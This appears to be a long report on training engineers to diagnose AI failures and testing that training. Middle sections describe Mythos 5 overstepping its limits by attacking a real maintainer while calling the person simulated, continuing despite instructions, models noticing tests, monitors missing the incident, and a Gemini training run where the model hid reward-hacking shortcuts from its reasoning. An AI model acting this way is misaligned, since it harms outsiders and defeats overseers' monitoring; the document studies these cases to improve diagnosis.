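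Participants weren't asked to do anything like that in any of these experiments. In the experiment with the simulated AI, there was no deeper cause to find because the researchers had set the AI to fail on certain topics.

Predicting errors can still be a first step in diagnosis. An engineer who notices that the hospital summariser fails only on long records has reason to suspect a length limit. A trainer could use the same kind of lesson to teach people to spot such patterns, then ask them for two possible explanations and a check that would tell them apart.

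### Teaching people to debug

There is more evidence on teaching people to find faults in ordinary software. *Context-Specific Instruction* (2025) compared different kinds of debugging instruction for novice programmers over several sessions. Instructions tailored to the code in front of them brought significant gains after one or two sessions. Their speed levelled off after the first session and their accuracy after the second. Training this short would be practical for a company to try with AI failures.

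*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) notes that people who learn to write code do not automatically learn to debug it, and that teachers often plant faults for students to find. Newer tools can generate the faulty programs. One of them, HypoCompass, has students learn by teaching, which pushes them to state and test their theories about a bug. The paper's own study examines how students respond to deliberate mistakes in code that an AI has written for them. The students practise finding faults in an AI's output but don't investigate why the AI made them.

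Debugging a machine learning model can be harder than debugging ordinary code. According to *Who's the Leader?* (2025), a problem in ordinary code tends to have one solution, while problems in machine learning code can add up and interact. In that study, novices thought aloud as they debugged a faulty training script with ChatGPT's help.

*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) studied how flattering AI assistants mislead novices, using a task that could be adapted for a training trial. Novices worked on two scripts that train a model, each with four planted mistakes, such as extreme values in the training data. They could check whether a change had helped by looking at the model's performance on the training and test data. The researchers chose different mistakes for the two scripts because they did not want practice on one to help with the other. A training trial would aim to measure that help. If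 people who had practised on one script did better on the other than people who had not, that would suggest that practice helps with mistakes they had not seen before, at least between two very similar tasks.

Flattery from AI assistants also matters for training, since engineers now do much of their debugging with them. If a trainee wrongly suspects the training data, the assistant may reply encouragingly and offer an hour's worth of suggestions for cleaning the data. One remedy is to have trainees write down their own theory and a way to test it before they consult the assistant.

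Much of the recent work on AI agent failures is about getting software to diagnose them. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) sorts research on debugging agents into recording traces, finding the component or step that failed, and repairing it. It has no category for training the people who do this work. *Insights Generator* (2026) says practitioners usually start from failed runs, read a few traces, and form theories. It presents a system that instead looks for patterns across a whole collection of traces. In one example, a pattern appeared in 94 of 112 failed runs in which the agent had used Python.

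People still have to judge what such a count means. If the same pattern appeared in 84% of the successful runs too, it would probably not explain the failures. Even if it was rare in successful runs, an engineer would still want to test the pattern by removing it and running the agent again. Trainees could practise this judgement on an automated tool's output by deciding which proposed causes to act on and what to check first.

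Commercial courses already teach people to do some of this work by hand. Since 2025, Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar have taught engineers and product managers to evaluate AI products, partly through a method they call error analysis. Students read many traces, note the first thing that went wrong in each, sort the notes into categories, and count the notes in each category. This is the closest of the teaching described here to an engineer's daily work, but the categories often describe failures without identifying their causes. If 30 of 100 traces fall under "ignored the customer's budget", the team knows what to work on first but still has to find out whether the budget ever reached the model. Trainees would need a system they could rerun to practise that step.

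## How AI failures differ from illnesses, aircraft faults and break-ins

A doctor who learned to recognise appendicitis in 1990 can still do so because the human body has not changed, but an engineer who learned the quirks of a chatbot's model last winter may now be working with a different model. Most of the evidence on learning from cases comes from medicine and aviation, so its value for AI depends partly on whether people can become skilled at diagnosing AI failures through experience.

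### When experience turns into skill

Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, psychologists from opposing schools, tried to settle when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose quick judgements were often right, while Kahneman had studied confident judgements that were often wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions. The work has to contain regular patterns, so that what a person observes reliably indicates what will happen next. The person also needs enough practice to learn those patterns, with quick, unambiguous feedback. Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well, but picking shares does not, because prices follow almost no pattern that a person could learn. Thirty years of practice can make a stock picker more confident without improving the picks.

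The software around a model is fairly predictable. A length limit cuts off the end of long inputs year after year and leaves short ones intact. The model's own behaviour is harder to predict, especially after an update.

Feedback is a bigger problem. An organization that undoes every recent change at once doesn't learn which one caused the failure, and a supplier may not tell its customers what it changed. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable, so a shortage of patterns also makes the feedback worse.

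Training can greatly improve the feedback learners get. When the trainer plants the fault, learners can find out within minutes whether their diagnosis was right, and they can work through twenty faults in a week instead of waiting years to encounter them. A course can't make a model behave more regularly, which is a reason to spend more of the time on the parts of the system around the model.

Kahneman and Klein wrote about quick recognition, like an engineer's hunch on first reading a trace. An engineer who tests each suspected cause with replays depends less on hunches, though a good hunch still saves time by helping them choose which replay to run first.

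### What would go out of date in a collection of cases

Lessons about which company's AI models to suspect can quickly go out of date, because a model's successor may behave very differently. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put eight recent models through 100 simulated security exercises and counted how often each tried to attack an outsider. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

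A case that teaches "this model tends to do this" soon goes out of date, as do the failure rates and menu settings it mentions. The comparison that exposed the fault stays useful much longer, because an engineer can run a saved input on the old and new versions of any model. Trainers could put a model version and a date on every case and rerun the important ones every few months. If the fault has gone, the case can still teach the method, as long as learners know they are unlikely to see the same symptom.

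An AI system can also give different outputs for the same input. *Rethinking Issue Resolution for AI/ML Systems* (Adnan, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 closed issues from four open-source AI projects. In one issue, developers of the machine learning library TensorFlow could not tell whether a patch had improved a model's accuracy, because each attempt to reproduce the problem gave a different result. Developers usually handled such variation with repeated runs and statistical tests. Only four of the 100 issues involved this kind of difficulty in verifying a fix, but most of the projects were tools for building models. The difficulty may be more common in products where a model writes free text.

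Engineers can easily underestimate how many runs they need to check a fix. If a fault shows up in one run out of ten, an engineer who applies a useless fix will still see ten clean runs in a row about 35% of the time. It takes 29 clean runs to bring that below 5%. A case that contains one bad output and one good one therefore teaches trainees to rely on too few runs. They will still need to count failures when the next model changes the exact rate. People can still develop skill despite this variation. Kahneman and Klein give the example of poker, which involves a lot of chance but has patterns a player can learn.

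Several causes can combine to produce an illness or air accident too, but the causes of an AI failure can lie in more kinds of material. Of the 64 issues that Adnan and colleagues classed as AI issues, 28 required changes outside the main code, including to prompts, training data, software libraries and machine settings. An engineer who reads only the main code's history would miss these changes.

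A particular combination of causes goes out of date as soon as one of them changes, but the method for finding such combinations stays the same. Four sets of replays, with the expired page, the new model version, both or neither, can show whether the refund chatbot fails only when the two occur together. The results given here are invented.

| | Expired page still in the search results | Expired page deleted |
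|---|---|---|
| Old model version | 2 of 50 answers wrong | 1 of 50 wrong |
| New model version | 41 of 50 wrong | 2 of 50 wrong |

Testing only the model, with the expired page in place, would have made the new version look like the whole cause.

An AI system can give a fluent explanation of its own failure that may be wrong, and this is the obstacle that least resembles aviation. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had accessed real outside systems during security exercises. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic at first treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. In September, Anthropic withdrew that diagnosis and regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely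 on what Claude said it believed".

In a later test, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the model's incident, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly reflected that judgement in only 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the signs, so something in the context must have affected how it interpreted them.

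If a case written in August had given "the model believed it was in a simulation" as its reference diagnosis, that diagnosis would have been out of date by October, but the record of what the model saw and did would still have been valid. Trainers should include a model's stated reasons in a case as one of the possible explanations for learners to test.

### Running the incident again

People investigating an AI incident can often restart the same model from a saved point, change the information it has and see what it does, as many times as their resources allow. Doctors cannot rerun a patient's illness without the fever to see what changes. Crash investigators can recreate a flight in a simulator, but with different pilots.

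On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 had acted against a real software maintainer who had no part in the exercise, while describing that person as simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs went beyond the exercise.

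Järviniemi and colleagues wanted to know whether the model had acted out of a reasonable misunderstanding. They worked in this order:

1. They stopped the record just before a harmful step and condensed it into a summary, as software routinely does in long tasks when a model's input fills up.
2. The original summary had used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems. They replaced these with neutral words, then added clarifications that the maintainer was a real person or that the internet was real. Some versions had none of these clarifications and others had up to 16.
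3. They let the model carry on from the edited summary, with another AI system imitating the responses of the outside world so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they stopped the model at the same point and asked it about the maintainer.
4. They ran 25 continuations at each level of clarification, 225 for each model, and had a model classify them.

| Possible explanation | What they changed or measured | What they found |
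|---|---|---|
| The model had too little evidence that the maintainer was real | Added up to 16 clarifications | It carried on in every run, even with all 16 |
| It did not realise that the action would do harm | Asked it directly | With about four clarifications, it usually answered that the action would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it carried on when resumed |
| Nothing had told it to stop | Added an explicit instruction not to attack, on top of the 16 clarifications | It carried on in 3 of 25 runs |
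| The evidence pointed to a simulation | Looked for 15 kinds of invalid argument in its answers | It used more of them than any other model tested, always in favour of a simulation |
| The fault is peculiar to Mythos 5 | Repeated the experiment on other models | Six of the seven models compared, including Mythos 5, often carried on in situations where they answered that doing so would cause harm |

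One of the invalid arguments was that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engages in "motivated reasoning", meaning that its reasoning leans towards conclusions that would let it finish the task.

The results are strong evidence against the explanation that the model simply lacked information, but weaker evidence for any alternative. The researchers drew up their list of invalid arguments from answers they had seen, and because the maintainer was real, a poor argument for that true answer would have been easier to overlook. But that would not explain why Mythos 5 used more invalid arguments than less capable models from the same company.

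Järviniemi and colleagues find it worrying that the model ever carried on after an explicit instruction. But the model stopped in 22 of 25 runs, although 16 facts about the maintainer had made no difference, and that matters just as much for a diagnosis. With only 25 runs, the true rate of carrying on could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

Anthropic's reruns of its own incident suggest that the position of an instruction matters too. The model stopped at once 90% of the time when a reminder of the task's limits came last in its input, but it stopped 40% of the time when the same reminder came three turns earlier. In another rerun, a single unambiguous line stating that the system was on the public internet made the model drop its original plan every time, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to carry the plan out. That seems to conflict with UK AISI's finding that facts alone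 did not stop the model. The incidents and starting points differed, so one rerun experiment is a weak basis for a general rule about a model.

Reruns have other limits, which trainers should teach along with the method. UK AISI changed several clarifications at once, so its experiment doesn't show which of them affected the model's answers. The wording of the question also mattered. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether the action would harm a real person, only three models showed a clear gap between answers and actions. Each rerun also began after the model had already taken some harmful steps, so it may have been inclined to continue.

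Unlike an engine on a test stand, a model can also notice that it is in a rerun, and may behave better because of it. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of the simulated exercises that the results it was seeing were fabricated, and Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the incident. Mythos 5 suspected a test of its behaviour in 2% of runs, and newer Anthropic models did so much more often. That may be why Mythos 5.1 did so well, but the researchers say they cannot tell.

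The reruns show which changes to the input alter the behaviour, but they cannot show how the model came to respond that way. UK AISI suspects the cause is training that rewards finishing tasks, but has little direct evidence because it did not have the details of the training. Anthropic had the training details for its own incident, but found no single root cause for the biased reasoning.

Few trainers will be able to rerun Mythos 5, but they can teach with the results. Learners could see the first two columns of the table, then write down what they expect in the third and what each possible result would rule out. Anthropic has published the full transcript of its Mythos 5 incident, so learners have a long record to work on. They can then do reruns themselves on a cheaper model with a planted fault.

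### How well AI systems find the cause

People may not need to learn to diagnose AI failures if a machine can read the trace and name the cause. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a machine can do this in *CUADebug*, using agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. They collected 204 failed runs in which people had marked the step where the run first went wrong and chosen one of 30 kinds of error. Two people agreed on the exact step in 86% of runs before discussing their answers.

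The diagnosing system can open any step of a run, compare the screen before and after that step, and submit a cause with evidence and a suggested correction. On the 144 failed runs by an agent based on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it agreed with people most often on the exact error and step when it used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Machine's diagnosis compared with the human label | Runs (of 144) |
|---|---|
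| Same kind of error, same step | 28 |
| Same kind of error, different step | 25 |
| Different kind of error, same step | 14 |
| Different kind of error, different step | 77 |

In 27 of the 102 runs where the machine chose a different step from people, it was one or two steps away. Only some of the disagreements about the kind of error were about fine distinctions. When Zhang and colleagues compared just the five broad categories, the machine agreed with people 53.5% of the time. People had put 54% of the whole collection into a single category, errors of planning and control, so always giving that answer might have done about as well. Agreement on the category rose to 61.1% with Claude 4.5 as the diagnosing model.

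The diagnoses were more useful than these figures suggest. Zhang and colleagues restarted each failed run just before the supposed error. The agent completed 20 of the 144 tasks without a diagnosis, 41 with the machine's diagnosis and 46 with the human one. Perhaps a warning about the right problem helps even if it points to the wrong step, or some runs had several errors worth fixing. The prompts and restart points differed between the methods, so the comparison is rough. In a more controlled version, the agent completed 18 tasks without a diagnosis, 31 with the machine's and 42 with the human one, so the human diagnoses had a clearer advantage.

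*AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers faults in ordinary cloud services. Its system solved 57 of 86 tasks in at least one of five attempts, compared with 36 for the best earlier system. This measure is generous, because an engineer during an outage doesn't know which of five answers is right.

They also trained a small model on 23 tasks and tested it on 63 others with types of fault it had not practised. Its average success on a single attempt rose from 33.7% to 42.9%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5's 41.3%, though the model still failed more than half the time. This is far transfer, which is hard to demonstrate in people, and researchers still dispute whether people have a general skill of diagnosis. The software that prepared the training examples removed the dead ends, but removing them from a case for human learners would be risky.

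All the models in these two studies are well behind the best ones of December 2026, so the scores probably understate what models can do now. Newer models have at least taken on work that no human team could do. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for further incidents and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Detecting a failure is easier than explaining it, though, and the monitors that Anthropic tested on a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's staff made much the same mistake in July.

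### Whether people still need to diagnose

One view is that people will need less diagnostic skill, just as they have needed less mental arithmetic since calculators. The best argument for this view is that engineers can check a machine's diagnosis with a rerun. If the machine attributes a failure to a length limit, and 50 replays without the limit all give the right refund rule, it hardly matters whether the engineer would have thought of that cause. In one comparison in CUADebug, machine diagnoses helped about as much as human ones, and models are improving quickly.

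The other view is that people need diagnostic skill to judge a machine's plausible diagnosis. In CUADebug, 116 of the 144 diagnoses differed from the human label in the kind of error, the step or both, yet each came with evidence, a correction and a statement of confidence. A successful rerun doesn't prove that a diagnosis is complete either, because it may not reveal a second cause, such as the expired refund page.

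In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced rated about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists went along with many wrong suggestions.

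Professionals may also lose skill by relying on AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the tool, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a different skill from working out why a system failed.

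Pilots may be a closer comparison. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their control of the aircraft had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. The study had no earlier tests of the same pilots, so it could not measure how much skill they had lost.

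For engineers, the best evidence is about how people first learn a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz right afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the gap was largest on debugging questions. The programmers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own. The study covered one short session, so it doesn't show the effects of working with an assistant for a year.

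These studies suggest that people need the skill to judge a machine's diagnosis, at least while the machines are often wrong. They don't show that case training would preserve this skill, because none of them tested it. They also suggest that engineers can no longer count on learning the skill at work. If an assistant deals with every outdated search index and cut-off input, a junior engineer gets little of the practice that Kahneman and Klein describe, and then has to diagnose the one failure that the assistant got wrong. Bainbridge made the same argument about factory operators in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), saying that they are left with the hardest cases and less practice when machines take over the routine work.

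Training could make up for some of that lost practice. Learners might diagnose a few planted faults without an assistant, then receive machine diagnoses of other failures, some right and some wrong in the ways that CUADebug recorded. For example, a diagnosis might be right that a wrong refund resulted from a passage missing from the model's input, but wrong that the search step lost it, when the serving software had removed it later. Learners would then choose the one check that would expose the mistake.

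## How to test whether the training worked

Courses usually end with a questionnaire that asks participants whether they liked the course and how confident they feel. Some also include a quiz on the cases. Neither requires participants to find the cause of a failure, so an engineer can praise the course and remember the refund chatbot case in detail but still be unable to work out why the next system went wrong.

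Earlier experiments show that confidence and recall can be misleading measures. The emergency doctors' confidence doubled after their tabletop exercise, but their knowledge scores barely changed. Gick and Holyoak's students remembered the fortress story but mostly failed to use it.

In the experiment by van Sassen and colleagues, the more confident doctors were probably right slightly more often. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.24, 0.42 and 0.13 in the three groups. None of these was statistically significant, but pooling them gives a correlation of about 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.44), which would mean confidence accounts for only about 6% of the variation in accuracy. Asking trainees how sure they are of each diagnosis is still worthwhile, because an engineer who is 90% sure of the wrong cause will probably stop looking. A course that raised confidence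 without raising accuracy could therefore make investigations worse.

### What medical examiners use

Page and Bordage developed key-feature questions for Canada's medical licensing exam. These questions cover only the steps in a case where candidates are most likely to go wrong. A question about the refund chatbot might give the complaint, the retrieved passage and the wrong answer, then ask which two things the candidate would check next. Candidates get no credit for routine work such as opening the log, so an exam can fit in many cases. The weakness is that the question writer finds the difficult step and points the candidate to it. A list of possible answers adds to this problem, because it can suggest checks that candidates would not have thought of.

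The script concordance test, which Charlin and colleagues introduced in 2000, measures how people revise a suspicion when they learn something new. An item for engineers might read, "You suspect the new model version. You learn that the old version gives the same wrong answer to the saved input. How does this change your suspicion?" The candidate answers on a scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely).

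A panel of experts answers the same items, and the most popular answer earns full credit. If six of ten experts choose −2, three choose −1 and one chooses 0, these answers earn 1, 0.5 and about 0.17 points. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage pointed out in 2013 that a candidate who chose 0 every time could outscore most candidates who used the scale as intended, because experts' answers often spread around the middle of the scale. The method also gives credit for opposite answers when the panel disagrees, even if one side is wrong.

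Staged cases, which release the evidence bit by bit, are closer to an engineer's work. Their main weakness as a test is that the answers depend on each other. Someone who misreads the first log may get everything after it wrong, and a later stage can give away the answer to an earlier question. You therefore learn much less about a person from ten questions about one incident than from one question about each of ten incidents.

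An older kind of staged case, the patient management problem, let doctors order tests freely and gave them points for useful ones. Because this rewarded thoroughness, experienced doctors who went straight to the diagnosis sometimes scored lower than less experienced ones who ordered everything. A test for engineers can avoid this by making each request use up time, as in the tabletop exercise with an imaginary hour. It can also lock each answer before showing the next stage, and have engineers state at the end how sure they are of the cause.

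### How well experts agree on a cause

To score any of these tests, the trainer needs a reference diagnosis. Experts can produce one by reading traces of real failures. Researchers have done this on a fairly large scale, mainly to test whether AI systems can find the same errors.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by systems in which several AI agents work together. Three experts looked for the "decisive error" in each run, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. This took them about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per run. They discussed the labels they were unsure of until they all agreed, then checked each other's work.

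Other collections label failures in different ways. MAST sorts failures of whole runs into 14 kinds. *TRAIL* (2025) marks each error in 148 traces and gives its type. For *CodeTracer* (2026), annotators started from a failed software test and worked backwards, asking at each point which earlier step had led to the problem. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people separately labeled 536 cases. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three hired experts who had passed an interview and a trial task marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure in 289 runs.

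The table shows how well people agreed. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Collection | What people judged | Published measure |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When (Zhang and colleagues) | The decisive error | Experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels before discussion |
| MAST | The kind of failure | Kappa 0.88 |
| *TRAIL* | Every error and its type | Reviewers changed 5.3% and 5.6% of the steps they checked in the two halves of the collection |
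| *CodeTracer* | The step that led to the failure | Kappa 0.73, on the 15% of runs that two people labelled |
| *Repair or Resample?* | The point of failure | All three people agreed in 74% of cases |
| *Repair or Resample?* | The exact set of failure types | Kappa 0.57 |
| In and colleagues | Every step that contributed | Experts differed in up to about 60% of cases |

These figures are hard to compare. MAST's annotators revised the categories over repeated rounds of labelling, so its 0.88 partly reflects how well they had learned to apply their own definitions. TRAIL's reviewers could see the existing labels, which makes agreement much easier to reach than labelling a trace from scratch. Most steps also had no error to correct. In TRAIL's programming half, only 192 of 1,010 steps had one.

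*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) later found problems in TRAIL that the low rate of changes had not revealed. For related problems, annotators sometimes marked the error where a tool ran and sometimes where the model wrote its text. Some explanations contradicted the text the annotator had marked. A trainee who correctly traced such a failure to its origin could lose points for disagreeing with the label.

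According to In and colleagues, many failures have no single right answer. In their example, one expert thinks an agent should have searched the web first, while another finds it acceptable to start by writing code, so the two blame different steps. This is a reasonable objection to scoring against one label, but some disagreements are about facts that an experiment can settle.

The definition in Who&When describes such an experiment, although its experts worked from the logs rather than running it. A trainer can correct the suspected step, let the agent continue from there many times, and compare its success rate with that of runs from the same point without the correction. If correcting either step 4 or step 9 makes the run succeed, the reference diagnosis should list both as acceptable answers. If correcting step 4 doesn't change the success rate, step 4 was probably not the cause, even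 if every expert chose it.

Asking another AI system to decide why a run failed is less reliable. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several models the same outputs and correct answers, and the models disagreed about why the runs had failed. It also found that about 75% of failures raised no error message and produced a plausible but unusable answer. A trainer who picks traces by searching for error messages would therefore leave most failures out of the test.

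Even with good labels, most real traces may be unsuitable as test cases. Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, tried to turn 242 diagnosed failures into test questions about what one AI agent should have known about another, and only 39 met all their criteria. Those questions were for AI models, and a test for engineers would have different criteria, but at the same rate a trainer would need about 220 diagnosed traces to get 36 usable cases. Selecting clear cases also makes the test easier than the job, because engineers can't skip ambiguous failures at work.

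### Planting the fault

The alternative is to plant the fault. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a 2025 exercise at Anthropic in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal. The goal was to get high scores from the reward models that grade answers during training, including by exploiting their flaws. For example, the model had learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it did not belong. Four teams who did not know the goal then had three days to investigate.

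Three teams had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it did not find the goal. With so few teams, the difference could have other explanations, but it is a good reason to give all trainees the same evidence. Otherwise, a test may measure what evidence trainees had rather than how well they used it.

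Because the researchers had planted the goal, they could say whether a team was right. But a trainer who plants a fault still has to show that it caused the failure in the test case. For example, a trainer might lower the length limit in a copy of the refund chatbot and see it start promising 60 days. If an expired help page is also in the search results, that page could be the real cause. The trainer should restore the old limit and check that the wrong answers stop, then ask a few engineers who don't know the answer to look for any other fault.

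Planted faults are also less realistic. Trainers can plant only faults they have thought of, and they tend to plant one at a time in a system that otherwise works. In the Anthropic exercise, the teams knew there was something to find, whereas an engineer with a queue of complaints may not know whether the system is at fault.

A good test could use mostly planted faults, plus some real incidents whose cause a rerun has confirmed, and report the two scores separately. If trained engineers did better only on planted faults, they might have learned what kinds of faults their trainers tend to plant.

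### A test item from a Google training run

Trainers can take some test items from published experiments, without building a new system. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut means earning a reward without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that recognises the test questions and prints the expected answers. The run was small and separate from the training of any model that Google released. The figures below come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

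The trainee first sees only this prompt: "During a training run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's written reasoning. A colleague concludes that the model now takes fewer shortcuts. What else could explain the drop, and what would you check first?"

| Possible explanation | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model takes fewer shortcuts | Look for shortcuts in its solutions, early and late in training, without reading the reasoning | Shortcuts have become rarer |
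| It takes them without mentioning them | Find shortcuts in the solutions, then see whether the reasoning mentions them | More of the shortcuts go unmentioned |
| The later tasks offered fewer chances | Give the early and late versions of the model the same tasks | The difference largely disappears |
| It describes shortcuts in other words | Have people read a sample of the reasoning | They find descriptions that the count of terms missed |

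The score depends on the check the trainee requests.

| Points | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | Accepts the colleague's conclusion |
| 1 | Suggests another explanation, but offers no check or one that relies on the model's own account, such as asking it whether it took shortcuts |
| 2 | Asks to examine the solutions separately from the reasoning |
| 3 | Also asks for a fair comparison, such as the same tasks for both versions or a second run without the penalty on reasoning |

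After the trainee answers, the trainer reveals another result. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the beginning of the model's training to 36.4% by the end. This does not show whether the total number of shortcuts rose or fell, but many people would conclude from it that the model had simply learned to hide its shortcuts.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 89 of them openly. If the 61% figure meant that openly discussed shortcuts had fallen by 61%, about 35 of those would remain at the end. About 20 silent shortcuts would bring the silent share to 36.4%. The total would then have dropped from 100 to about 55, and the colleague would have been largely right.

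However, signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, which supports the opposite conclusion. If actual shortcuts rose by the same amount, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 silent and 80 open. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, while open ones would have fallen by only about 10%. The 61% figure is based on a count of terms, and a model can use fewer of them while still mentioning most of its shortcuts. A trainee who asks what the 61% measures deserves credit even if they don't do this arithmetic.

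Google also had a comparable run in which the part of training that gave out penalties no longer had access to the model's reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that the penalty caused the model to mention shortcuts less. Two runs can differ for other reasons, so a very good answer would also include a request for repeated runs.

The item tests whether someone can question a tempting conclusion, but not whether they can find a clue in a long trace. For a real exam, the trainer should write a new item with the same structure, since trainees may have read about this run.

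### How many cases a test needs

One good answer to the Google item could be luck, or the trainee may happen to know a lot about training. A test needs enough cases for such accidents to average out. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a rough number:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

Here, k is the number of cases, r is the reliability of a single case (how closely people's scores on one case match their scores on another), and R is the reliability wanted for the whole test. An R of 0.8 means that about 80% of the variation in people's scores reflects lasting differences between them, and the rest is noise. If r is 0.1, reaching an R of 0.8 takes 0.8 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.2) = 36 cases.

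| Reliability of one case (r) | Cases for R = 0.7 | Cases for R = 0.8 | Cases for R = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21 | 36 | 81 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 10 | 21 |

These values of r are illustrative, because nobody appears to have measured the reliability of cases about AI failures. They match the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that researchers have typically found between doctors' scores on two cases. At 15 minutes a case, a test with R = 0.8 would take 2.5 to 9 hours.

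Chamberland and colleagues' results also suggest that a handful of cases is too few to compare individuals. The control group averaged 71% on the four practice cases, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. If all the students had been equally skilled and each answer had been marked simply right or wrong, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 23 points. The researchers gave half marks for partly correct answers, which reduces the effect of luck. The students therefore probably did differ in skill, but four cases were too few to identify the better diagnosticians reliably.

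A company can measure r for its own cases in a pilot. If a ten-case test has a reliability of 0.6, a single case has a reliability of about 0.13, and the company would need 27 such cases to reach 0.8.

The formula assumes that the cases are roughly interchangeable. Scores on ten cases about length limits would probably correlate well and give a high R, but they would measure only whether people can recognise length limits. A test of diagnosis should cover many causes, even though this lowers r and makes the test longer.

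A company needs this much reliability to decide who may lead an investigation. It can use a shorter test to find out whether a course works, because then it is comparing averages over many people.

### A trial that could answer the question

Chamberland and colleagues' experiment is a good model because it used random assignment, equal study time and a delayed test. They also mixed the jaundice cases with unrelated ones, such as fainting and kidney failure, to make the practised diseases harder to spot. The person who scored the answers did not know which group each student was in. However, the experiment lacked a group that had not worked on the cases at all.

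A trial of this training could recruit 128 engineers and randomly assign half to four hours of worked cases. The other half would spend four hours on something that might also help, such as reading the system's documentation and short summaries of the same incidents, including their causes. If the trained group then did better, extra time or knowledge of the incidents would be unlikely to explain the difference. A third group could repair planted faults in a practice system, which would show whether the cases are a better use of the time than repair practice, but would raise the total to 192 participants.

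The trial should also prevent differences in case difficulty from looking like differences in transfer. The organisers could split eight causes of failure into two sets of four. Half of the trained engineers would practise on set A, with causes such as length limits and outdated search indexes, and the other half on set B, with causes such as altered instructions and faulty tools. All would take the same test, so a case from set A would measure near transfer for the first half and far transfer for the second.

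| Test cases | Number | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Causes the engineer practised, in new products | 8 | Near transfer |
| Causes the engineer did not practise | 8 | Far transfer |
| Complaints about systems that work correctly | 4 | Whether the engineer sees faults that are not there |

In one of the cases without a fault, a customer might misread the date on a receipt and complain about a refused refund. The correct answer would be that the chatbot applied the rule properly, citing the order record as evidence. Without these cases, an engineer who always blamed the length limit would still score points whenever it was the cause.

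Engineers should take the test about a month after the training, in their usual workplace, and its title should not mention the course. Catrambone and Holyoak's comparison exercise nearly lost its effect when the setting changed, and a test given right after the workshop could not detect such a loss. Each engineer should take the test only once, because in Landman's experiment an earlier test may have evened out the groups.

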